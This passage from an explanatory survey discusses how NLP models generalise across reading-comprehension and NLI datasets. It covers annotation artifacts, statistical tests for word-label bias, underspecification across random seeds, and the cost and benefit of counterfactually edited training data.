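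In other cases, the form of the questions mattered more. WikiHop's questions are pairs, such as a person's name and "place of birth", rather than sentences. No model trained on another dataset got more than 12.6% of them exactly right, but further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples taught the models the format and raised scores to about 50%.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) repeated many common tests of this kind with 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For 14 pairs of training and test datasets, all for classification tasks, at least one model scored over 90% and lost no more than three points on the new data. No reading comprehension model managed this. The best SQuAD models scored about 91 F1 on SQuAD and 67 on NewsQA. But Talmor and Berant cite a human score of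 only 69.4 F1 on NewsQA, so most of that 24-point difference may come from NewsQA's difficulty and disagreements about its answers.

### From SNLI to MultiNLI

SNLI and MultiNLI should be easier to compare than most pairs of datasets, because workers followed very similar instructions and the main difference is the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI. Four of them were:

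| | SNLI to SNLI | SNLI to MultiNLI | MultiNLI to MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM that reads in both directions | 86.1% | 55.7% | 73.1% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 76.8% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The LSTM lost 30.4 points between the first two columns. About 13 are due to MultiNLI being harder, since the LSTM lost that much even with the right training data. The other 17.4 come from training on SNLI instead. BERT lost 6.4 points to the harder test and 8.5 to training on SNLI. Its earlier training on ordinary text probably made it less dependent on the language of captions. KIM's database of word relations, which had helped so much when one word of a caption changed, made little difference here.

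BERT also did worse on SNLI when it was trained on MultiNLI, which covers several kinds of text, than when it was trained on SNLI's own caption-based examples. It scored 80.4% instead of 90.4%.

After training on SNLI, BERT scored only 56.9% on SICK, about what it would get by always answering "neutral". The score is low partly because the two datasets define the labels differently. One SICK pair describes a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a gravel road. The correct label in SICK is neutral, because these could be different children. BERT answered "contradiction", which would be reasonable under SNLI's same-photo rule.

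### Training on several datasets together

If a model depends too much on the habits of one dataset, a mixture might help. Talmor and Berant took 15,000 examples from each of five large datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), so the mixture was the same size as their SQuAD training set. They also tried a mixture five times as large. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on five datasets that were not in the mixture:

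| Tested on | 75,000 examples from SQuAD | 75,000 from five datasets | 375,000 from five datasets | Tested dataset's own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ (web searches) | 23.6 | 34.0 | 36.1 | 30.8 |
| CWQ (multi-step questions) | 12.0 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ComQA (questions from a public website) | 20.0 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 51.6 |
| WikiHop | 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 52.9 |
| DROP | 5.5 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 17.9 |

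Models trained on the mixture beat models trained on the same number of SQuAD examples on all five tests. Making the mixture five times larger helped less than switching from SQuAD to the mixture. But variety was useful mainly because it made a close match between training and test data more likely. The first three tests use web search results as passages, and a model trained only on the version of TriviaQA with such passages did about as well on them as one trained on the small mixture. The advantage of the mixture is that nobody has to know in advance which dataset will match best.

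Combining datasets also helped against Jia and Liang's distractors. A larger version of BERT scored 66.3 F1 on them after training on SQuAD alone and 73.1 after training on the large mixture. In NLI, the gains were small. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis combined SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on SICK rose from 56.9% to 59.1%.

The largest test of this approach was a 2019 competition called Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). Its organisers, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (*MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, 2019), gave ten teams the same six training datasets, including SQuAD, and tested their systems on twelve others, six of them unknown to the teams. The best system, from Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT model. It scored 84.1 on new questions from the six training datasets, so unfamiliar datasets were still considerably harder.

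Every team trained on the same mixture, so the competition can't show how much the mixture helped. Much of the improvement came from replacing BERT with XLNet, which the top three systems all used. Special training methods made less difference. One team trained its model to hide which dataset a question came from. This added 1.9 points to a small BERT model but only 0.4 to a larger one.

Fisch and colleagues also trained their BERT model further on each of six test datasets. Under the reasoning of inoculation by fine-tuning, a quick recovery would suggest a gap in the original training data. BERT improved by 4.6 points on average but caught up with Baidu's system on only one dataset. Baidu's system therefore seems to have had a stronger underlying model, although some of the additional training sets had fewer than 2,000 questions.

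Miller and colleagues tested several of the competition's models on their own new questions. The best model, from Apple, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and well above what the straight line predicted. Many of the others showed little or no such improvement, although they had the same additional data, and all of them still scored well below people.

### Does a good score elsewhere mean a model avoids shortcuts?

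A model can do well on a new dataset by using the same shortcut that worked on the old one. Sen and Saffari tested five models and found that more of them answered a question correctly when it shared more words with the passage, even if the question came from an unfamiliar dataset. When a question had no answer, a large overlap made the models less likely to recognise this.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this possibility. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them popular downloads and five that they trained themselves, both by their scores on other datasets and by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near the question's words or the first name of the right type in the passage.

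To measure how much each model relied on a shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's development questions into those the shortcut would answer correctly and those it would not. They then calculated how much less accurate each model was on the second group. The average drop over the five shortcuts ranged from 3.6% for the least reliant model to 7.2% for the most reliant.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a dataset is a good test for these shortcuts, the models that score highest on it should rely least on the shortcuts, and τ should be high.

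τ was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, about 0.75 for NewsQA and 0.70 for SQuAD's own development questions, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. Comparing two of the ten models by their Natural Questions scores would identify the less reliant one only about 55% of the time, compared with about 85% for ordinary SQuAD scores.

One possible reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each dataset, the TriviaQA and SearchQA models relied on these shortcuts about five times as much as the SQuAD model. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best test of the ten models and SearchQA was one of the worst. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting also contributes. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search results, and those in Natural Questions contain references. Scores on these datasets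 may depend largely on how well a model handles this formatting, but the study did not test this by removing it.

With only ten models, a τ of 0.25 could easily arise by chance, and the differences among the better test datasets are too small to show which is best. The researchers also measured reliance only on SQuAD questions, which may give SQuAD scores an advantage in the comparison. A model that avoids all five shortcuts could still depend on others that nobody has identified.

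## Why does collecting more examples of the same kind not cure the problem?

More data from the same process reduces errors due to chance, but it reflects the same writing habits and has few pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels. Many different rules can also still fit it about equally well. Talmor and Berant gained more from varying their training data than from making the mixture five times larger.

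### A biased process stays biased

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, calculated what happens to writing habits as a dataset grows. (Gardner had also led the work on contrast sets.) They began with an ideal. In a *competency problem*, no single feature of an input, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. If there are two equally common labels, 0 and 1, this means that for every feature *x*:

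p(y = 1 | x) = 1/2

All the information is then in how the features combine. For example, "amazing" can appear in praise, in sarcasm or after "not", so a fluent reader judges a film review by the whole sentence. In real reviews the word usually signals praise, but Gardner and colleagues regard that as a fact about how often people use it in each way, and they think a test of language understanding should control for it.

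They then modeled a writer's habits as a tendency to discard certain ideas. The writer thinks of an example from the ideal distribution. If it has feature *x* and label 0, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and thinks of another. The writer keeps everything else.

Suppose the writer has 200 ideas with the feature, 100 for each label. All 100 with label 1 survive, and so do 100 × (1 − r) of those with label 0. Among the surviving examples with the feature, the share with label 1 is:

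p(y = 1 | x) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0, the share with label 1 is 50%, and with r = 1 it is 100%. With r = 0.2, 100 examples with label 1 and 80 with label 0 survive, so the share is 55.6%. Nobody writes sentences exactly this way, and Gardner and colleagues offer the procedure only to approximate the outcome.

This formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. If *n* examples have the feature, the observed share varies around p = 1/(2 − r) with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For r = 0.2, that is about 5 percentage points when n = 100 and 0.5 points when n = 10,000. The observed share could easily be 50% by chance in the smaller sample, but will almost certainly be between 54% and 57% in the larger one. More data leaves the bias the same size but makes it a more reliable clue, so a model can learn it more easily.

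The same arithmetic gives a test for bias. A feature fails the test if its observed share is above:

1/2 + z / (2√n)

Here *z* is the number of standard errors by which the researcher requires a feature's share to exceed one half. With z = 2.33, an unbiased feature has a 1% chance of being flagged as biased. The expected share for r = 0.2 reaches this threshold at roughly 440 occurrences. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing them all with z = 2.33 would wrongly flag about 280 words for each label. Gardner and colleagues divided the 1% risk by 28,000, which raises z to about 4.96. A feature with r = 0.2 then needs roughly 2,000 occurrences to reach the threshold.

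SNLI has three labels, so its threshold starts from one third instead of one half:

| Occurrences of a word in SNLI | Share with one label that counts as bias |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 57% |
| 1,000 | above 41% |
| 10,000 | above 36% |
| 100,000 | above 34% |

Far more words fail this test than the earlier lists based on pointwise mutual information would suggest. The evidence is strongest for very common words, such as "there" for entailment and "for" and "to" for neutral. ("For" and "to" may come from the reasons and purposes that workers added to neutral captions.)

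Far fewer words failed the test in a random 24% of SNLI's training data. Each word's expected bias is the same in a smaller sample, but it is harder to distinguish from chance. The test also treats every occurrence of a word as independent, although SNLI's examples share photos and writers, so a few words just above the threshold may be false alarms.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether models pick up such slight biases. They gave single words, instead of sentence pairs, to a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that other researchers had trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical association and the 50 with the weakest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, which has about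 a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2.2 points. This fits the idea that models learn a bias more thoroughly from more data, but the RTE model was a different model, a version of RoBERTa, and RTE may be less biased. Single words are also unnatural inputs, and the models may treat the same words differently in sentences.

Hiring more writers helps only if their habits differ. If one writer avoids "amazing" in negative reviews and another avoids it in positive ones, the two biases partly cancel out. Habits that come from the instructions, or from how most people use a word, remain no matter how many people write examples. SNLI already had about 2,500 workers, and they all saw the same example about dogs in a field.

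### Which correlations are spurious?

Gardner and colleagues call every correlation between a single word and a label *spurious*, meaning that a model which understands language should not need it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questioned this using the example "The pizza was amazing". Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both occur mostly in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would probably not use "amazing" as a criticism. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on reviews from a new source than one that relies on "amazing".

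Eisenstein also showed that a competency problem would require a very strange kind of English. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. In both halves, 90% of reviewers state their opinion directly ("was delicious", "was disappointing"), and 10% negate the opposite ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). "Delicious" then appears in a positive review 90% of the time, although the reviewers are all writing normally. "Delicious" and "wasn't" would both be uninformative only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contained a negation. Even then, adding "not" to a review would reverse its meaning. Word counts alone can't show which words matter, so Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task must decide which correlations are dangerous.

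Gardner and colleagues had acknowledged one such case. When they applied their test to the task of deciding which word a phrase belongs to, it flagged the combination of "have" and "of". An "of" phrase practically never belongs to "have". In "We have a cup of tea", for example, "of tea" belongs to "cup". A model should learn this pattern because it is a rule of English.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two probabilities that separate these cases. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature in an example would change the example's label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on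 sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

Shared words in NLI are like "not" in this respect. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing "actor" to "teacher" in the second sentence makes the pair neutral. A model that ignored shared words would do worse at the task, but it is a mistake to treat them as enough to establish entailment.

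Joshi and colleagues tested models on non-entailed sentence pairs that share many words, taken either from HANS or from MultiNLI itself. RoBERTa got 56.2% of the HANS pairs and 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs right, while BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so a low HANS score reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as too much reliance on shared words.

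Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, asked whether researchers could or should remove all these correlations. Their smallest example is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four phrases. It will then get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it can only guess the label of "good" on its own. To prevent this, researchers could balance pairs of words as well. But then "very good" would be negative half the time, and a model could no longer learn anything from the phrases. If researchers balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the labels would be random.

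Real data contains shortcuts of this more complicated kind. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) describes patterns in SNLI that match parts of the premise with parts of the hypothesis. Each pattern occurs in fewer examples than simpler features made from the same words, but it predicts the label better.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that perfectly balancing a dataset would remove useful knowledge. When someone asks "Who is the president of the U.S.?" without giving a date, it is sensible to name the current president, although the answer for 2019 is different. A model needs such defaults because people leave most of the context unstated. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help a model generalise.

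These objections are good reasons to reject the claim that every correlation is a flaw, and they make perfect balance a poor goal. They don't affect the calculation about sample size, because a correlation produced by the way examples are collected will persist as long as they are collected that way, whether or not it is harmful. The objection to SNLI's hypothesis clues also doesn't depend on a general theory of which correlations are spurious. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a correct label is weak evidence of understanding if a model could have guessed it from one of them.

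### Missing neighbours

Even a dataset without biased words might not show which small changes to a sentence matter. The clearest evidence that "not" reverses a sentence's meaning is a pair of sentences that differ only in that word, and independent writers rarely produce such pairs.

To see how rare they could be, describe every example by *d* yes-or-no features, and call two examples *neighbours* if they differ in exactly one. There are 2^d possible examples, and each has *d* neighbours, so two examples drawn at random are neighbours with probability d/2^d. A dataset of *n* examples contains about n²/2 pairs. The expected number of neighbouring pairs is therefore about:

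n²d / 2^(d+1)

For n = 570,000, roughly the size of SNLI, this gives:

| Features | Expected neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 4,500 |
| 40 | about 6 |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹⁷, practically zero |

With 100 features, researchers would need about 160 trillion examples to expect a single pair.

Neighbours matter because they reveal a rule's *sensitivity*, which at a given example is the number of features that would each change the label if changed alone. A rule that depends only on whether "nobody" is present has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere. PARITY, a rule that depends on whether the number of "yes" features is even, has a sensitivity of *d*, the total number of features, because changing any one of them reverses the label. Gardner and colleagues point out that without neighbours, a rule with low sensitivity can fit all the data even if the correct rule is much more sensitive. A learning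 method that tends to find simple rules may well find the wrong one. Neighbours with different labels exclude the less sensitive rules, which is one reason for adding edited examples to training data.

Some evidence suggests that transformers tend toward such rules. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats sensitivity as a measure of complexity, because the output of a low-sensitivity rule depends on fewer parts of the input. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, for long enough strings of zeros and ones, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely computes a rule that has low sensitivity on many of those strings. In their experiments, this tendency remained after training. A transformer can compute PARITY with the right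 weights, but training does not produce them.

However, the theorem has little bearing on short captions. It also implies that transformers can't learn to report the first digit of a string if the string is long enough, even though that rule is simple and has a sensitivity of only 1.

Real text is also far from a random draw. Most combinations of words never occur, common ones recur constantly, and each SNLI premise comes with at least three hypotheses. SNLI must therefore contain many more near neighbours than the formula predicts, but they are concentrated on common subjects. This fits Glockner and colleagues' results for ESIM, which did well on colours and badly on planets. Another half a million captions of everyday photos would add many more mentions of colours but very few of planets.

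### Many rules fit the same examples

If several rules fit the training data about equally well, chance can decide which one a model learns. This probably explains why the 100 copies of BERT had similar MultiNLI scores but very different HANS scores. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT. They differed only in their *random seeds*, the numbers that determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that chooses the label.

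On MultiNLI's 9,815 development pairs, two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. But on the HANS pairs for which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, McCoy and colleagues found that the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Accuracy varied most on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", on which the worst copy scored 4% and the best 76%. The copies shared some weaknesses, such as the passives, on which none scored above 4%.

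The MultiNLI score could hardly have revealed these differences. Only 261 training examples, less than 0.1% of the set, contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. If such counterexamples are equally rare in the development set, it contains about seven. Getting all seven wrong would lower a copy's score by less than 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.2 points by which the scores of the 100 copies varied.

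The successful and unsuccessful copies also differ internally. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that they lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error. Training can end in either basin with about the same result on MultiNLI.

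D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently elsewhere. They pretrained a larger BERT five times with different seeds, then trained each version on MultiNLI 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI. The correlation between their rankings on MultiNLI and HANS was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. MultiNLI scores would therefore be almost useless for choosing the best of these models on HANS. They would be somewhat more useful for the spelling test from *Stress Test Evaluation*, where the correlation was about 0.4.

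Underspecification is a different problem from the bias in SNLI's hypotheses. Using the clues in the hypotheses raises a model's SNLI score, so a model that didn't use them would probably score lower on the held-out test. When a task is underspecified, a model with a better rule can get the same test score as a model with a worse one, but nothing in training favors the better rule. More examples from the same source don't change this if both rules get nearly all of them right.

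Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) studied an extreme case in which two rules fit every training example. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving the first "does" or "do", or by moving the one that belongs to the main verb. English follows the second rule. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but the training questions included no such sentences.

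Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 random seeds on each training set. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. On sentences where the rules disagree, the results depended on the other training sentences, which the models had to copy unchanged. With some mixtures of these, some models ended up near 100% and others near 0%. Still others kept switching between good and bad results during training and never settled on a rule.

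Seeds can also matter for much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more among the three runs than with any change the paper tested in the data or training method. The main accuracy score was itself unstable, unlike BERT's on MultiNLI. Three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

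### When more data does help

More examples help when they cover cases that the existing ones leave out. Qin and colleagues showed this with training sets of a fixed size. Models that saw no sentences with a clause inside the subject, such as one about a unicorn who doesn't sing, never learned the correct rule for forming questions. When all the sentences they had to copy contained such a clause, models usually learned the rule, although they had never turned one of these sentences into a question.

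The sentences for copying also needed variety. With fewer than five different grammatical structures, models memorised those structures and couldn't handle new ones. Results were unstable with 5 to 20 structures, but with at least 50, models reliably learned the correct rule. However, when 99% of the sentences for copying were of the simpler kind, increasing the variety among the remaining 1% made models settle on the wrong rule. Variety helped only if the data also contained enough evidence for the correct rule. The experiment used an artificial language with 72 words and symbols, so these numbers don't apply directly to English.

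Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried something similar with MultiNLI in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They asked whether BERT had failed on HANS because it lacked the necessary grammar or because MultiNLI had not taught it to use grammar it already knew from pretraining. If the second explanation was right, a few examples of one construction should also improve BERT's results on others.

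They wrote a program that swapped the subject and object of MultiNLI sentences. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added up to 1,215 such pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%, but its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose:

| HANS premise and wrong conclusion | MultiNLI only | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
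|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 28% | 73% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager" | 41% | 89% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned", so "The managers heard the secretary" | 2% | 50% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | 1% | 13% |

For HANS pairs that swap subject and object, 101 added examples raised accuracy to 53%, and 405 raised it to 100%. Adding sentences with their words in random order did not help. BERT did get somewhat worse at pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer.

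The improvement on other constructions supports the second explanation, but passives are an exception. BERT may not have learned passives well enough in pretraining, or it may need many more examples of them.

In principle, more MultiNLI data could also have supplied the missing cases. But if crowdworkers kept producing counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic at the same rate, they would have to write about 600,000 more pairs to get another 405. In about half of those 405, a negation in the premise would give the model an easier way to find the answer.

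How many counterexamples are enough also depends on the model and how long it trains. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, trained models of different sizes on the same MultiNLI data and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS:

| Model | Passes through the training data | MultiNLI | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap gives the wrong answer |
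|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, smaller version | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

The smaller BERT barely learned the distinction. After six passes it answered "entailment" less often, but it averaged about 53% over the two kinds of pair, only slightly better than guessing. The larger RoBERTa averaged 96%, even though MultiNLI has few counterexamples.

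Bandel and colleagues suspect the advantage of larger models comes from pretraining. Before any NLI training, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were only 4% to 8% better than the smaller ones at predicting words in common kinds of sentences, but 15% to 33% better in unusual ones. A model that is better at learning from rare sentences in pretraining may also learn more from the rare counterexamples in MultiNLI.

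## Do training sets built by editing examples give more robust models?

If independent writers rarely produce near neighbours, researchers can ask for them directly. A worker takes an existing example, the *seed example*, and changes it as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. *Counterfactually augmented data* is training data extended with these edited examples. The unchanged words now occur with more than one label, and the changed words show what the label depends on.

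Training sets built by editing examples should have weaker annotation artifacts. It is less obvious that they produce better models than the same number of independently written examples, or than as many as the same money would buy.

### Editing SNLI pairs

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI and had Mechanical Turk workers make four edited versions of each. For two versions, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis, once for each of the other two labels. For the other two, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the pair neutral.

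Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data, which left a training set of about 1,700 seeds and 6,600 edits.

Most of the original hypotheses' clues become useless in this set. Each original hypothesis appears three times, with three different premises and three different labels, so a model can't learn its label without looking at the premise. Kaushik and colleagues trained an LSTM on the hypotheses alone and BERT on complete pairs:

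| Training data | Hypothesis only, SNLI test | BERT, SNLI test | BERT, revised premises | BERT, revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 60.2% | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 seeds and edits | 44.0% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| All of SNLI | 69.0% | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7% on the SNLI test pairs, so the edits removed well over half of the advantage that the hypotheses gave. Training with the edits raised BERT's score by 20 points on pairs with revised premises and lowered it by about four on ordinary pairs. BERT trained on all of SNLI, 60 times as much data, scored ten points lower on revised premises than BERT trained with the edits, but higher on revised hypotheses.

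But the same workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the revised training pairs and the revised test pairs, so high scores on those test pairs are open to the same doubt as high scores on SNLI's own test set. Kaushik and colleagues did not test their NLI models on text from other sources.

Training on edited examples made models better at judging opinions in text from new sources. Workers edited film reviews to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. BERT trained on 3,400 original and edited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on 3,400 ordinary ones. It also gained about four points on both Yelp reviews and Twitter posts.

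### Editing BoolQ questions on a fixed budget

Khashabi and colleagues asked how researchers should spend a limited budget on training data. They expanded about 4,000 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ to about 17,000. Workers saw a question, its passage and its answer, and had to add or remove at most four words in the question to reverse the answer. For example, a worker could change "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) to "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes).

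Workers kept editing each question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the right answer, even if it still answered correctly. Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers dropped any that were ambiguous or that the passage didn't answer.

A seed and its edits form a *cluster*. Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs *r* units, where *r* is the *cost ratio*. A cluster of *c* questions contains one seed and *c* − 1 edits, so *C* clusters cost:

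b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

Take a budget of b = 1,500, clusters of four questions and a cost ratio of 0.33. Each cluster costs 1 + 3 × 0.33 = 1.99 units, so the budget pays for 1,500 / 1.99 ≈ 754 clusters, or about 3,015 questions. Without edits it would pay for 1,500. The advantage shrinks as edits become more expensive:

| Cost ratio | Clusters of four | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 754 | 3,015 |
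| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on samples of this kind. They measured robustness on 339 of the expert edits from BoolQ's contrast sets, and generalisation on 260 yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset. They report that, at a cost ratio of 0.6, the edited sets made the model 9% more robust and improved its generalisation by 4.5%, with no loss on ordinary BoolQ questions.

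Those numbers need some caution because a figure caption in the same paper gives the gains at that ratio as only 3% to 5%, and 4.5% of 260 questions is about 12.

The advantage disappears on two of the three tests when edits cost as much as new questions. With 3,700 questions in total, models did equally well on those tests whether the questions came from 3,700 clusters of one or 951 clusters of about four. This result is still useful to people who can't collect more examples, such as researchers working on a language with little data, because they can edit the examples they have instead.

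The paper's appendix also reports models trained on the full datasets. BoolQ's ordinary training set has 9,427 questions and the edited one has 9,727, so the comparison is almost equal in size:

| Training data | Ordinary BoolQ | Workers' edits | Expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| Seeds and edits | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| Both sets together | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% |

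The model trained on edits scored ten points higher than the ordinary model on other edits by the same kind of worker, but slightly lower on the experts' edits, by about six questions. It also scored 7.5 points lower on ordinary BoolQ, probably because its 2,408 training clusters covered far fewer topics and passages. The combined set did best on both kinds of edits and on MultiRC, but it was twice as large.

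### The equal-size test on SNLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models on outside data, which the original SNLI experiment had not done. They trained RoBERTa separately on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 seeds and edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seeds alone. To reduce the effect of chance, they drew five samples of ordinary pairs and trained 20 models on each training set.

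On MultiNLI, the edited set did better than the seeds alone but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. The results were similar on most of the challenge sets. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, however, the edited set did worse than the ordinary pairs, and even worse than the seeds without any edits. So 6,600 additional examples had made the model less robust to an irrelevant negation. (On HANS, all the models scored below 3%, so that test couldn't separate them.)

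Huang and colleagues then counted the distinct sequences of words in each training set:

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 seeds and edits | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edited set had only about 70% as many distinct sequences of two to four words as the ordinary set, because the editors were told to change as little as possible. Edited examples give the model precise contrasts, but less new vocabulary and fewer new situations than newly written examples. On MultiNLI, this advantage and disadvantage seem to have roughly cancelled out.

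### What does an edit cost?

The results for BoolQ and SNLI are more similar than the papers' titles suggest. In both, edited examples worked about as well as the same number of new ones. Khashabi and colleagues recommend editing mainly because they expect it to be cheaper, while Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in it because they assume it takes just as long.

There is little evidence for either assumption. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one "might cost" $0.60, which gives the ratio of 0.33. BoolQ's own questions came from Google searches, so there was no price for writing them to compare. At SQuAD's pay and speed, a new question cost about $0.12, less than one of these edits. This is only a rough check because the tasks and years differ, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the $0.60 estimate.

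Huang and colleagues took their assumption from *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020). Bowman's team timed professional annotators as they wrote three hypotheses for a Wikipedia sentence, the premise. Some annotators started with empty boxes, while others edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise in every version of the task.

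The annotators in that experiment edited a premise to make a hypothesis, but they never altered a finished pair. Kaushik and colleagues' workers did, taking about four minutes for each revised sentence. If both timings are typical, editing an NLI pair takes about three times as long as writing a new one. However, the timings come from different workers, and nobody has timed the same people on both tasks.

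Bowman and colleagues also found that fewer artifacts do not guarantee more useful training data. Hypothesis-only accuracy was 57.9% when annotators wrote hypotheses freely and 40.4% when they edited a copy of the premise. The researchers then used 8,500 pairs of each kind to prepare RoBERTa for SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks that succeeded GLUE. RoBERTa averaged 72.2 after training on freely written hypotheses, 69.6 after training on edited ones, and 67.3 without any NLI training. The researchers suspect that writing freely produced more useful examples, with artifacts as a tolerable side effect. However, SuperGLUE measures usefulness for other tasks, not robustness in NLI.

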